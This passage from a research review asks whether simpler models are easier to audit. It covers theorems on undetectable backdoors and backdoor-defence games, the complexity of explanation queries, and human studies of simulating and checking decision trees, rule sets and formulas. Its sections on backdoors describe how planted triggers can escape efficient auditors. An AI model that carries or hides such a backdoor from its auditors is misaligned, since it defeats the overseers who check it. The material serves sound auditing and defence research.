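*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, 2024) studies black-box audits that web platforms manipulate. If a platform's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling for estimating properties such as the gap in approval rates between two groups. In the paper's experiments, models with greater capacity to fit arbitrary data were harder to audit reliably. This capacity is a property of a whole class of models, so counting the rules in one policy doesn't measure it.

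### Backdoors that efficient auditors cannot find

An attacker can make the testing problem far worse than in the 16-leaf example. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it held back, but these checks will miss bad behaviour on rare inputs.

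Two theorems concern efficient auditors, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem (polynomial time). The first assumes, as much of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient black-box auditor can find even one input on which the backdoored and clean versions differ.

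Keeping the final model simple can protect against a backdoor, even though starting with a simple model does not. The backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe adds machinery to the model, and they do not try to hide it from someone who reads the model. A tree small enough to check leaf by leaf would have no room for that machinery.

In the second theorem, the auditor has the full description of the model and its training data but still can't tell whether there is a backdoor. This result is much narrower than the first. It applies to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen features, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices or graphs are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Still, a network with hidden layers can't be shallower than this, so a low depth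 score would not reassure an auditor here.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that stay undetectable even if the auditor has unlimited computing power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues, however, that the backdoors attackers install by tampering with training data are not of this kind. Its theorem covers only classes that an algorithm can learn efficiently.

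A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies defenders who query a suspect model to build a clean one. It shows that this can't beat learning from scratch for every possible distribution of inputs, so the defence needs assumptions about the data. Its methods work when the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as one that is almost linear, however complicated the attacker makes the suspect model.

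### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, made the defender's task easier. Their defender doesn't have to decide whether a model has a backdoor, only whether one particular input triggers it. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker picks a clean function *f* from some class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
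3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

The trigger has to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look identical even in a very simple class.

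With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of winning depends almost entirely on *ε* and the class's VC dimension *d*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A defender can always win with probability at least 1 − 15*dε*, and an attacker can limit any defender's probability of winning to at most 1 − (*d* − 1)*ε*/2 or 1/2, whichever is higher.

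Suppose the VC dimension *d* is 100. If the backdoor acts on one input in 16,384, the defender can win at least 90% of the time. If it acts on one input in 16, the attacker can keep the defender from doing better than chance. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, even though rare flaws are harder to find by random testing, because a class with a low VC dimension allows few arbitrary exceptions. A function in that class that makes a very rare exception must also be unusual in some other way.

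The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's own outputs. Most of these samples contain no input that triggers the backdoor. The defender then runs the new functions on the suspicious input and flags it if most of their outputs differ from the suspect function's.

This strongly supports the idea that simplicity helps auditors, but it concerns the simplicity of a class of policies rather than of a single policy. An auditor can count the leaves of one decision tree, but VC dimension is defined only for a class. A short program doesn't necessarily come from a simple class either, because the richness of the class of three-line programs depends on the programming language.

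The unlimited defender may need exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied efficient ones. If an algorithm can efficiently learn any function in a class from random examples, the class also has an efficient defence. Some classes have an efficient defence but can't be learned efficiently, at least if programs can consult a shared source of random answers. But no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of *and*, *or* and *not* gates. This theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, and that two programs with the same behaviour can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can tell which is which, which is a strong form of obfuscation.

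At the other extreme, if the policy is a decision tree and inputs are uniformly distributed, the defender only has to run the tree once and check how deep the input's leaf is. The defender raises the alarm if the leaf receives at most a *δ*/*s* share of inputs, where *s* is the maximum number of leaves and *δ* is the acceptable probability of error. The guarantee holds as long as *ε* is below *δ*²/*s*².

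In the example with the chain, *s* is 26 and *ε* is 1/16,384, so the defender can guarantee a success rate of just under 80% by raising the alarm at depth seven or more. The check does better than that in this example, because every leaf of the clean tree is at depth four and the trigger's leaf is at depth 14. But it would never detect the flipped leaf, which is no deeper than the others. Random testing would find that flaw almost at once, so the two methods work well together.

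The check works because a rare condition in a tree shows up as a long path, but other forms can disguise it. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula with a backdoor that acts on a single input, although every gate receives only common patterns. Rewriting the formula in another form exposes a part that almost never switches on, and they suggest that a defence for formulas might have to rewrite them first. They leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with limited depth, so it isn't clear that a depth limit would help with circuits as it does with trees.

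### Which questions are easy to answer about a tree?

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classes of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. It covers decision trees (and a slightly more general kind of diagram), linear models, and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs. In this table, "fast" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The other entries are complexity classes whose hardest problems have no such algorithm unless P = NP.

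| Question | Tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* inputs change the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these input values force this output? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Do some *k* or fewer of the input values force this output? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get a "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

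An auditor asks the second question to check a suspected trigger, such as whether a humidity of 41.7% always turns the heating on. Answering the fourth lets an auditor calculate, without sampling, how often a known flaw acts. Both questions are easy to answer for trees, which supports the usual view that trees are easier to audit than neural networks. Neither trees nor linear models are easier to audit overall, because each is easier than the other for one of the questions.

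Barceló and colleagues used a finer theory to compare networks of different depths. They showed that, under a standard type of assumption and with limits on weight size, the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six. Their proof requires a large difference in depth, so it doesn't show that the question is harder for seven layers than for six.

Finding an unknown trigger is harder than checking a suspected one. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies the problem of deciding whether setting given input positions to some combination of values from a finite list can force a network to produce a chosen output, whatever the rest of the input. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for standard networks, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than certifying that small changes to an input can't change the output. For a decision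 tree with yes-or-no inputs, the problem is in NP, because Barceló and colleagues' result makes each candidate trigger fast to check.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) found a "stark contrast" between decision trees and rule sets or rule lists, with the rule-based models harder to explain even though they look simpler. Each input reaches exactly one leaf of a tree, whereas rules can overlap, so what one rule does may depend on the others. A simplicity measure that rates a list as simpler because it has fewer rules could therefore favour the version that is harder for a program to analyse.

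*ExplAIner* (2026), which introduces a language for asking questions about classifiers, proves that some of these questions are very hard to answer even for a single decision tree. For models that combine several trees, the number of trees still seems to be a reasonable proxy for how hard they are to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that explanations become tractable as the number of trees falls, although how tractable depends on the type of explanation. Reducing the number of models does not have the same effect when the models combined are linear.

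### From a class of policies to one policy

The depth check's guarantee covers every tree within its size limit, so an auditor can rely on it for a particular tree if the inputs and the attacker fit the assumptions. A hardness theorem implies only that some members of a class are hard, so a particular policy in that class may not be. For example, any decision tree can be rewritten as a circuit, which puts it in a class with no efficient defence, but an auditor who turns it back into a tree can still use the depth check.

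Hardness theorems also describe how the work grows as policies get larger, so they don't directly apply to a policy of fixed size. A tree over 14 yes-or-no inputs has only 16,384 possible input combinations, and a computer can try them all in a moment. With 100 such inputs, there are far too many combinations to try.

The backdoor theorems of Goldwasser and Wurm also differ in kind, and as Wurm explains, neither implies the other. The cryptographic result shows that backdoors an attacker builds in a particular way are undetectable to efficient auditors. It doesn't cover accidental bugs or reward hacks, which nobody has tried to hide. Wurm's result covers networks in general, but most of the networks people train could still be easy cases. Wurm cites some evidence against assuming this, a proof by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, exact verification of such networks stays hard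 on average even after small random changes to their weights.

A question's computational complexity can be a misleading guide to how easily a person can answer it. An algorithm can quickly answer three of Barceló and colleagues' four questions for a tree with a million leaves, which no person would read. The remaining question, about the smallest set of values that forces an output, is NP-complete for trees in general, but a person can answer it at a glance for a tree with four leaves. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures human understanding.

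The theorems also don't help estimate *r*, the time a person takes to check one rule. *r* is constant in the reading model, but people may slow down as a policy gets longer, since they have to remember earlier rules to understand later ones. In that case, a policy with twice as many rules would take more than twice as long to read, and simplicity would help auditors more than the model predicts. People may also skim a long policy, which would save time but make them miss more flaws.

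## Can people predict the behaviour of smaller models better?

People can usually predict smaller models better, but in the most carefully controlled experiments they are only faster, not more accurate, and they sometimes say they prefer the larger model. Participants in these experiments work out a model's output or answer questions about it, and are not given a flaw to find. The results show whether a low proxy score goes with better simulation, but not whether people who simulate well find more flaws.

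### The time one more rule takes

The formula for reading time in the previous section depends on how long a person spends on each rule, which can't be derived from theory. Two studies by largely the same team came close to measuring it. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*, and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 for *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*.

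Both studies used decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. Their order doesn't matter, so a reader can scan for the rule that applies. The rules described which foods an imaginary alien likes, or which drugs suit its symptoms. The researchers chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. In one example, it is the weekend and the alien is coughing. One line of the decision set defines "windy" as checking the news or coughing, and another recommends fruit and grains on windy weekends, so the participant should accept a meal of fruit and grains.

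Narayanan and colleagues asked participants only to verify recommendations. Lage and colleagues also asked their participants to simulate the model by choosing the recommendation themselves. They added counterfactual questions about whether a recommendation would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed.

The experiments varied three kinds of complexity. For size, the researchers changed the number of lines, from two to ten, and the number of terms in each rule's output. They also added up to five intermediate concepts, such as "windy". Some decision sets named each concept on its own line, and others spelled it out inside the rules. The researchers also changed how many times the facts about the alien appeared in the rules. This table shows how many seconds each change added to the time taken to answer correctly.

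| Change | Narayanan, recipes | Narayanan, medicine | Lage, recipes | Lage, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more output term | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts slow readers the most, followed by size and then repetition. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, going from two lines to ten added eight or nine, and going from two repetitions to five added between three and six. They found the same order in both domains and all three tasks. They point out that designers of decision sets have put much of their effort into reducing overlap between rules, which amounts to reducing repetition, the factor that slowed readers least.

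The top of this ranking is more secure than the rest. After Lage and colleagues corrected for running many statistical tests, new concepts had a significant effect in both domains, size in only one, and repetition in neither. (The paper's text lists the domain where size mattered as recipes, but the p-values in its table suggest it was the medical one.) The order also depends on how much the experimenters changed each factor. In the medical domain, one more repetition added more time than one more line, although the estimate for repetition is too noisy to distinguish from zero. In the earlier study's medical experiments, eight more lines added about 26 seconds, while four more concepts added only 18.

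The time people take per line differs by a factor of about three between two studies with very similar materials, so it would be unwise to apply either figure to a real policy. Both figures are probably also too low for an audit, because participants only had to find the line that applied to one alien, whereas an auditor has to compare every line with what it should say. These experiments also don't show whether people take longer per line as a policy grows, because the analysis assumes that every line adds the same amount of time, and ten lines is still a very small policy.

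### Slower, but rarely less accurate

None of the three kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy in Lage and colleagues' experiments. One reason is that they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could take longer over hard questions. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a fuller account of the same experiments, describes pilot studies in which time limits greatly reduced accuracy because people guessed when time was running out. An auditor with limited time might therefore make more mistakes on a larger policy than on a smaller one.

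The researchers also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and a few people who seemed distracted, which left 367 of the 900 recruits. These exclusions make sense for measuring time, but they remove the people most likely to make mistakes on a long decision set.

Narayanan and colleagues found small effects on accuracy in the medical domain. People made more mistakes when the decision set had more lines, but fewer when it had more concepts. The researchers suggest that some kinds of complexity make readers think more slowly and carefully. If so, a proxy that predicts reading time could still be wrong about whether errors rise or fall.

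Model size had a clearer effect on accuracy in an earlier study, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011). Business students who had never used decision tables, trees or rules classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. A later review of such studies, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019), reports that the students were less accurate, slower and less confident with larger models, although the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that a model stops being useful in practice beyond some level of complexity.

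The equivalence task is the closest of these to auditing, because an auditor who knows the intended policy has to decide whether the actual policy matches it. But in practice, auditors rarely have the intended policy written out in the same format as the actual one.

### How much of the model a question involves

The kind of question affected people's performance more than the size of the model did. In Lage and colleagues' size experiments, a counterfactual question took 14 to 21 seconds longer than a simulation question, as much as 14 to 18 extra lines would add. People also got counterfactual questions wrong more often. Auditors need these questions to check for discrimination, for instance by asking whether an applicant of a different race would have received the same decision.

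Lage and colleagues found that the three kinds of complexity ranked the same way in every task, so they suggest that future studies could save money by using only the simulation task. This is reasonable for choosing between ways to simplify a decision set. However, people can do all three tasks by simulating the model, so the matching rankings are only weak evidence about tasks that require more than simulation. Lage and colleagues leave it to future work to connect their results to finding errors.

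Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, separated the size of a tree from the difficulty of the question. They varied the number of leaves from 3 to 11, the number of branches at each test from two to four, and the question depth from one to seven. Question depth is the depth of the deepest leaf that someone has to reach to answer a question. Their 98-question survey had 69 participants. Each person answered questions about every kind of tree, because people differ so much in speed and accuracy that comparing separate groups would have required far more participants.

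Question depth was the most important of these factors, although earlier work had mostly ignored it. It depends on the question as well as the tree, since a large tree can have shallow leaves and many questions may need only those. Piltaver and colleagues therefore propose measuring comprehensibility with a weighted sum of leaf depths, much like average decision path length.

An average of this kind can be low even when the question an auditor needs to ask has a large depth. In the previous section's example, a backdoor behind ten extra tests raised the average path length of a 16-leaf tree only from 4 to about 4.125. Questions about ordinary inputs would still have a depth of 4, so people would probably answer them as easily as before. A question about the trigger would have a depth of 14, twice the largest depth in the survey.

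### The same policy in different forms

People sometimes understand a larger model better than a smaller one of a different kind. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) took a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that predicts diabetes risk and distilled it into a single tree with 31 nodes. They compared this tree with a much shorter rule list by asking 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning five questions about each.

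The students were more accurate with the tree. One question required them to see which parts of the model mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 91% answered it correctly with the tree, compared with 65% with the rule list, where only the first three lines were relevant. A rule in a list applies only if all the rules before it have failed, and many students had trouble keeping track of this.

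Bastani and colleagues had to adapt each question to the structure of the model, so some of the difference could come from the questions. But other results suggest that people do better with formats in which they can find the relevant part without working through the rest. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people described the behaviour of decision sets faster and more accurately than that of rule lists. Piltaver and colleagues report that the students in Huysmans and colleagues' study did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. A rule count doesn't capture this advantage, and the format that people find harder can even have fewer rules.

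The same students also answered questions about a learned policy for balancing a pole on a cart. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between a tree with 15 nodes and a smaller decision set. One question was whether the policy ignores the cart's position, as in theory it should. It does not, probably because the cart always started from a similar position in training. This is close to an audit question, except that the experimenters named the possible flaw and the students only had to check for it.

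The two models in each of these comparisons differ in what they do as well as how they look. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by showing the same driving policy in four forms. Each of 231 participants saw a decision tree, a description in ordinary text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a program of if-else statements. They first watched the car drive in a simulator and predicted its next actions in four situations, then made the same predictions again with the explanation in front of them.

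People got about one more of the four predictions right with the tree than with either kind of text. The researchers also added up each participant's confidence in their right predictions, subtracted their confidence in the wrong ones, and compared the result with the same person's total before the explanation. On this measure, both the tree and the program did better than the simplified text. The policy was the same throughout, so its effective complexity can't explain these differences.

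The average result was reversed for people with little experience of computing, who predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. One participant wrote that the program was "functionally useless" for the task. A proxy that ignores who is reading must therefore be wrong for either inexperienced or experienced readers, at least when it compares different forms.

More recent user studies of learned policies have not tested size. *ReShap* (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree and had them predict its actions, as in the 2025 Ms. Pac-Man experiment described earlier, which had 30 participants. To limit the effort for participants, the researchers showed each person only four situations and gave everyone the same tree.

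### The shortest description of a concept

All the measures so far depend on how someone happened to write the model down. Psychologists have also tested one that doesn't, called Boolean complexity, which is the number of literals in the shortest formula that defines a concept using *and*, *or* and *not*. For example, "red, or not red but square" has three literals, but it means the same as "red or square", so the concept's Boolean complexity is two. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Boolean complexity can be computed, and for small concepts this is easy.

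In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, Feldman (2000) found that the length of the shortest formula for a concept correlates with how hard people find the concept to learn, as Lage and colleagues note. This is probably the best evidence that a formal measure of length can track human difficulty, because the measure uses the shortest formula rather than the one someone wrote, and so measures effective complexity.

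Lage and colleagues infer from Feldman's result that people will also take longer to process decision sets with more complex logic. However, people usually learn a concept by working it out from examples, while the participants in Lage's experiments had the rules in front of them. Feldman's result may therefore apply more to a black-box auditor, who has to infer the policy from its outputs, than to one who reads the policy.

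Boolean complexity also depends on which connectives the formulas may use. "Red or square, but not both" needs four literals with *and*, *or* and *not*, but only two if the language has a connective for "exactly one of". This is a much smaller version of the problem of choosing a language. To predict human difficulty, researchers would need to know which connectives people find basic.

Short descriptions can also be hard to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from Munroe, in which a driver must take every left turn except those onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. This rule might compress a long route into one sentence, but a driver would much rather have a list of turns.

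Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, found another way people depart from the shortest description. Participants wrote programs for a robot that has to switch on all the lights on a grid. They could save instructions by putting a sequence of moves into a subroutine and calling it several times. People favoured shorter programs and programs that ran in fewer steps, but they reused subroutines more than either preference predicts. For example, two solutions to one puzzle both have 13 instructions, and people more often wrote the one that calls its subroutine three times and takes 18 steps than the one that calls its subroutine twice and takes 15.

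This seems to conflict with the finding that readers are slower when a decision set names its concepts. Writing a program is a different task from reading one, but the kind of concept may also matter. Lage and colleagues used each named concept only twice, and the names didn't suggest their meanings. For example, "windy" meant coughing or checking the news. They cite a study by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster. A well-named concept that appears in many rules might therefore still save readers time.

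### What people say they understand

Larger models do best when the evidence is people's opinions, which are also the easiest evidence to collect. In *User-oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability*, Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) showed students pairs of models and asked which was easier to understand. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students preferred larger models for data about labour negotiations, which they were expected to know something about, and smaller ones for data about contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson's explanation is that extra steps can help people follow a decision if they know the subject. Piltaver and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that complexity makes models less understandable, but only the contact-lens result, as Fürnkranz and colleagues describe it, supports that. The students gave only opinions, so the study doesn't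 show that they could predict the larger models' outputs more accurately.

Experts may want more detail too. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. The doctors preferred a model that listed the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this kind of preference directly. They distinguish comprehensibility, which is how few mistakes people make when applying a model, from plausibility, which is how readily people accept it. Their participants saw pairs of learned rules, one short and one long, that mostly covered similar numbers of cases and were about equally accurate. In one pair, the short rule classifies a mushroom as edible based on its smell, while the long one uses four conditions, such as a broad gill and a brown spore print. Participants said which rule was more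 plausible, without checking whether either was true.

The researchers collected 1,002 judgements of 158 pairs of rules and used Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure the rank correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility. The correlation was 0.37 for rules about mushrooms and 0.20 for rules about the quality of life in cities, so people tended to prefer the longer rules. It was close to zero for traffic accidents and films. People did not significantly prefer shorter rules in any of the four domains.

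People may prefer longer rules partly because they misread the word "and". Adding a condition to a rule can only reduce the number of cases it covers, but readers may take "A and B" to mean everything in either group, as in "he invited friends and colleagues". Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with an entry quiz that tested for this mistake. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. Anyone who makes this mistake would also misread the trigger of a backdoor, which often consists of several conditions that must all hold.

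Participants' ratings also didn't match their performance in Tambwekar and colleagues' experiment. They rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, although on average they predicted the car's actions better with the tree. They also viewed the explanation more favourably if the car had reached the finish line in the first video than if it had crashed, even though the policy was the same. Ratings matched performance better in Lage and colleagues' experiments, where people rated questions that took longer to answer as harder. But participants received a fixed payment, so taking longer also lowered their hourly pay, and Lage and colleagues warn that this could explain the match.

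People also pay little attention to how many cases a rule covers. In another of Fürnkranz and colleagues' experiments, participants saw how often each rule was right and how many films it applied to. One rule was that English-language films get bad ratings, which was true of 52% of 995 films. Another limited this to films from 2010 and was right for 53% of 55 films. Across all the pairs of rules, people found rules more plausible if they were right more often, but the number of films made no detectable difference. If auditors read policies in the same way, they would not find a rule odd just because it applies to very few cases, as a backdoor usually does.

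## Do people catch more mistakes in simpler models?

There is little experimental evidence so far that people catch more mistakes in simpler models. In one series of experiments, people who could read a model's formula were worse at correcting one of its biggest errors than people who couldn't. Unlike most of the simulation studies, these experiments tested whether people notice that something is wrong, but only two of them varied how complicated the model was. The rest varied how much of the model people could see or which tool they used to look at it.

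### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments, usually with a model's help. The simpler version of the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The larger version kept these numbers and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the price it gave. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and both versions gave the same rounded price for every apartment but one. Almost the only difference among the four groups was therefore how the model looked. Most comparisons of trees and rule lists lack this control.

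In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the real price. The first guess measures how well they could simulate the model, and the distance between their final estimate and the model's prediction measures how far they departed from it.

Ten of the twelve test apartments were ordinary. The last was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment at about $1.5 million. People without a model gave lower estimates.

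People who saw the two-feature formula were by far the best at simulating the model. The published test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other three groups. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, even compared with those who saw no formula.

But people who saw a formula corrected the $1.5 million price less than people who did not, by about $37,000 in the first experiment. This table shows the effect in each experiment, in standard deviations. A negative number means people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price.

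| Experiment | People compared | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | −0.19 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | 598 | −0.34 |
| 3. People give their own estimate before they see the model | 802 | −0.01 |
| 4. People no longer guess what the model will say | 397 | −0.37 |
| 4. The same, with a warning that the apartment is unusual | 403 | 0.00 |

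These effects are small compared with the effect on simulation, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if readable models were easier to check.

The results for the eleventh apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, are less clear. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million, and it sold for $649,000. In the first experiment, seeing the formula had no significant effect on how far people's estimates were from the model's price, but the paper also reports that seeing it made those estimates significantly less accurate. These results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate close to the model's inflated price is also far from the sale price.

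Whether people see the formula is a matter of access, though, and these experiments measure simplicity by the number of features. The effect of that number on the results for the three-bathroom apartment is uncertain. It was not significant in the first experiment (*p* = 0.29), barely significant in the second (*p* = 0.04) and clearly significant in the third (*p* = 0.001), where the two-feature and eight-feature groups differed by about $43,000. The published tests show that the groups differed, but not which one corrected the model more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect of the number of features and used only the two-feature model in the fourth experiment. The experiments therefore provide much more evidence about showing people a formula than about shortening it.

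### Why seeing the formula might hurt

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, since people looking at a formula may not notice that the apartment is strange. The other is that people stay close to a number they have already written down. Those who saw the two-feature formula could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million, and this guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People without the formula tended to guess too low a prediction, because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd number of bathrooms. Staying close to that lower guess made their own estimates better. If this second explanation is right, people corrected the model's error less well because they could simulate the model more accurately.

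In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer had an effect. This result fits both explanations, because participants had already looked closely at each apartment, and the screen showed their own estimate instead of a guess about the model.

The fourth experiment separated the two causes by dropping the guess about the model. The effect came back, so the guess can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this warning, seeing the formula made no difference to estimates for the $1.5 million apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the effect fell from −0.35 to −0.16. The smaller effect was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too uncertain to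 show that the effect had disappeared.

This is good evidence that attention matters, and weaker evidence for information overload, because a warning would also help someone who had noticed the bathrooms but trusted a formula they could follow. If overload were the problem, the eight-feature formula should also have done more harm than the two-feature one, but the difference was not statistically significant in either of the first two experiments (*p* = 0.07 and 0.13).

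The researchers found the model's weakness by reading its formula. They saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms and designed the strange apartments to exploit this. They add that a black-box model would have been harder to debug. Like auditors, they were looking for a flaw and could choose their own test cases. The participants priced one apartment after another without being asked to look for errors. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much a readable formula helps someone looking for flaws.

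Readable models may also help people make ordinary predictions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) found that people who could see how a model predicts demand for bikes tended to make smaller errors. The paper suggests that they may have relied on the model more when adjusting its predictions. This would reduce errors when the model is right, which is most of the time, and increase them when it is badly wrong.

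### Could these rules lose the game?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave people a task much closer to an audit. Participants read rules for the blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid, and judged whether the rules guaranteed that blue would win. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for saying what must be true at every moment, or at some moment, within a period of time. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable, but none had tested this on people other than their authors.

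A specification limits which plans blue may follow but doesn't list blue's moves, so many different plans can satisfy it. For each specification, participants chose among three answers: blue always wins, no plan can satisfy the specification, or the specification allows a plan in which blue loses. Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases and earned more for each correct answer.

The average accuracy was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who called every specification valid without reading it would have averaged 50%. People still seem to have done a little better than choosing at random between the three answers, which would give 33%.

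The researchers measured complexity by the depth of the specification's syntax tree (2 to 4) and its number of symbols (17 to 49). Neither significantly predicted whether people answered correctly. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and the format made no significant difference either. Many said they preferred the text. People who knew more about formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such logic, did better, but the correlation was modest (0.28).

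Siu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that short specifications can be hard to audit than that longer ones are no harder. They point out that all of their specifications were short compared with what most mobile robots need, and that errors rose slightly with both measures of complexity. They think stronger influences may have hidden an effect of complexity. The low accuracy could also have hidden one, because people who can barely judge the simplest specifications can't do much worse on more complicated ones.

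### Tracing one plan and ruling out the rest

People made most of their mistakes on flawed specifications. They got most answers right when the specification was valid but most wrong when it allowed blue to lose, and the difference between right and wrong answers was large in both cases (0.82 and −1.12 standard deviations). Some of the wrong answers on flawed specifications may have come from people who saw that the specification was flawed but chose the wrong reason.

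Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one plan that wins and then stopped. That is enough to show that blue can win, but the question was whether blue must win:

- A specification is valid if at least one plan satisfies it and every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It allows a loss if even one plan that satisfies it loses.

Suppose the rules require blue to avoid the red team and reach the flag, but leave out the requirement to carry the flag home. A reader who imagines a sensible plan will probably have blue bring the flag back, and conclude that blue wins. To find the flaw, they have to imagine a silly plan that still obeys the rules, such as one where blue reaches the flag and leaves it there.

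People can simulate a specification accurately and still fail to detect its flaw, mainly because they may trace only plans that don't reveal it. If 95% of the plans that a specification allows are wins, a person who picks three at random and traces each one correctly has an 86% chance of seeing only wins (0.95³). A simpler specification makes each plan quicker to trace, but it may not allow fewer plans. A shorter list of rules often allows more, because it has fewer restrictions.

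Siu and colleagues compared their results with data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a specification. Those participants did better, but they also had relevant training and only two answers to choose from. Two of the three groups still had more trouble with sequences that violated the specification than with sequences that satisfied it.

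Experimenters can hide this problem by choosing which cases people see. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) removed every negative film review containing the word "movie" from a model's training data, so the model learned to treat the word as a sign of a good review. The fault is easy to notice in an explanation of a review that contains the word. But fewer than 3.3% of reviews do, so someone reading reviews at random would need more than 30 on average to reach the first one. Idahl and colleagues criticize most earlier studies for showing people only the cases with the bug and ignoring how quickly people could find it. Even in the apartment experiments, one test case in six was strange, far more than an auditor could usually expect.

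### Why people accept flawed policies

Siu and colleagues call the tendency to accept specifications an affirmation bias. They connect it to older psychology findings that people take longer to process negative statements than positive ones, and avoid the extra effort. This bias is especially harmful in auditing because it leads auditors to miss flaws.

The pattern could also arise because auditors fail to find flaws, even if they have no preference for saying yes. An auditor who finds nothing after ten minutes can't tell whether the policy is sound or the search was poor. If they answer "no flaw" in both cases, they will do well on sound policies and badly on flawed ones, just as the participants did. A warning about bias might help with a preference for saying yes, but only a better way of searching would help someone who can't find the flaw.

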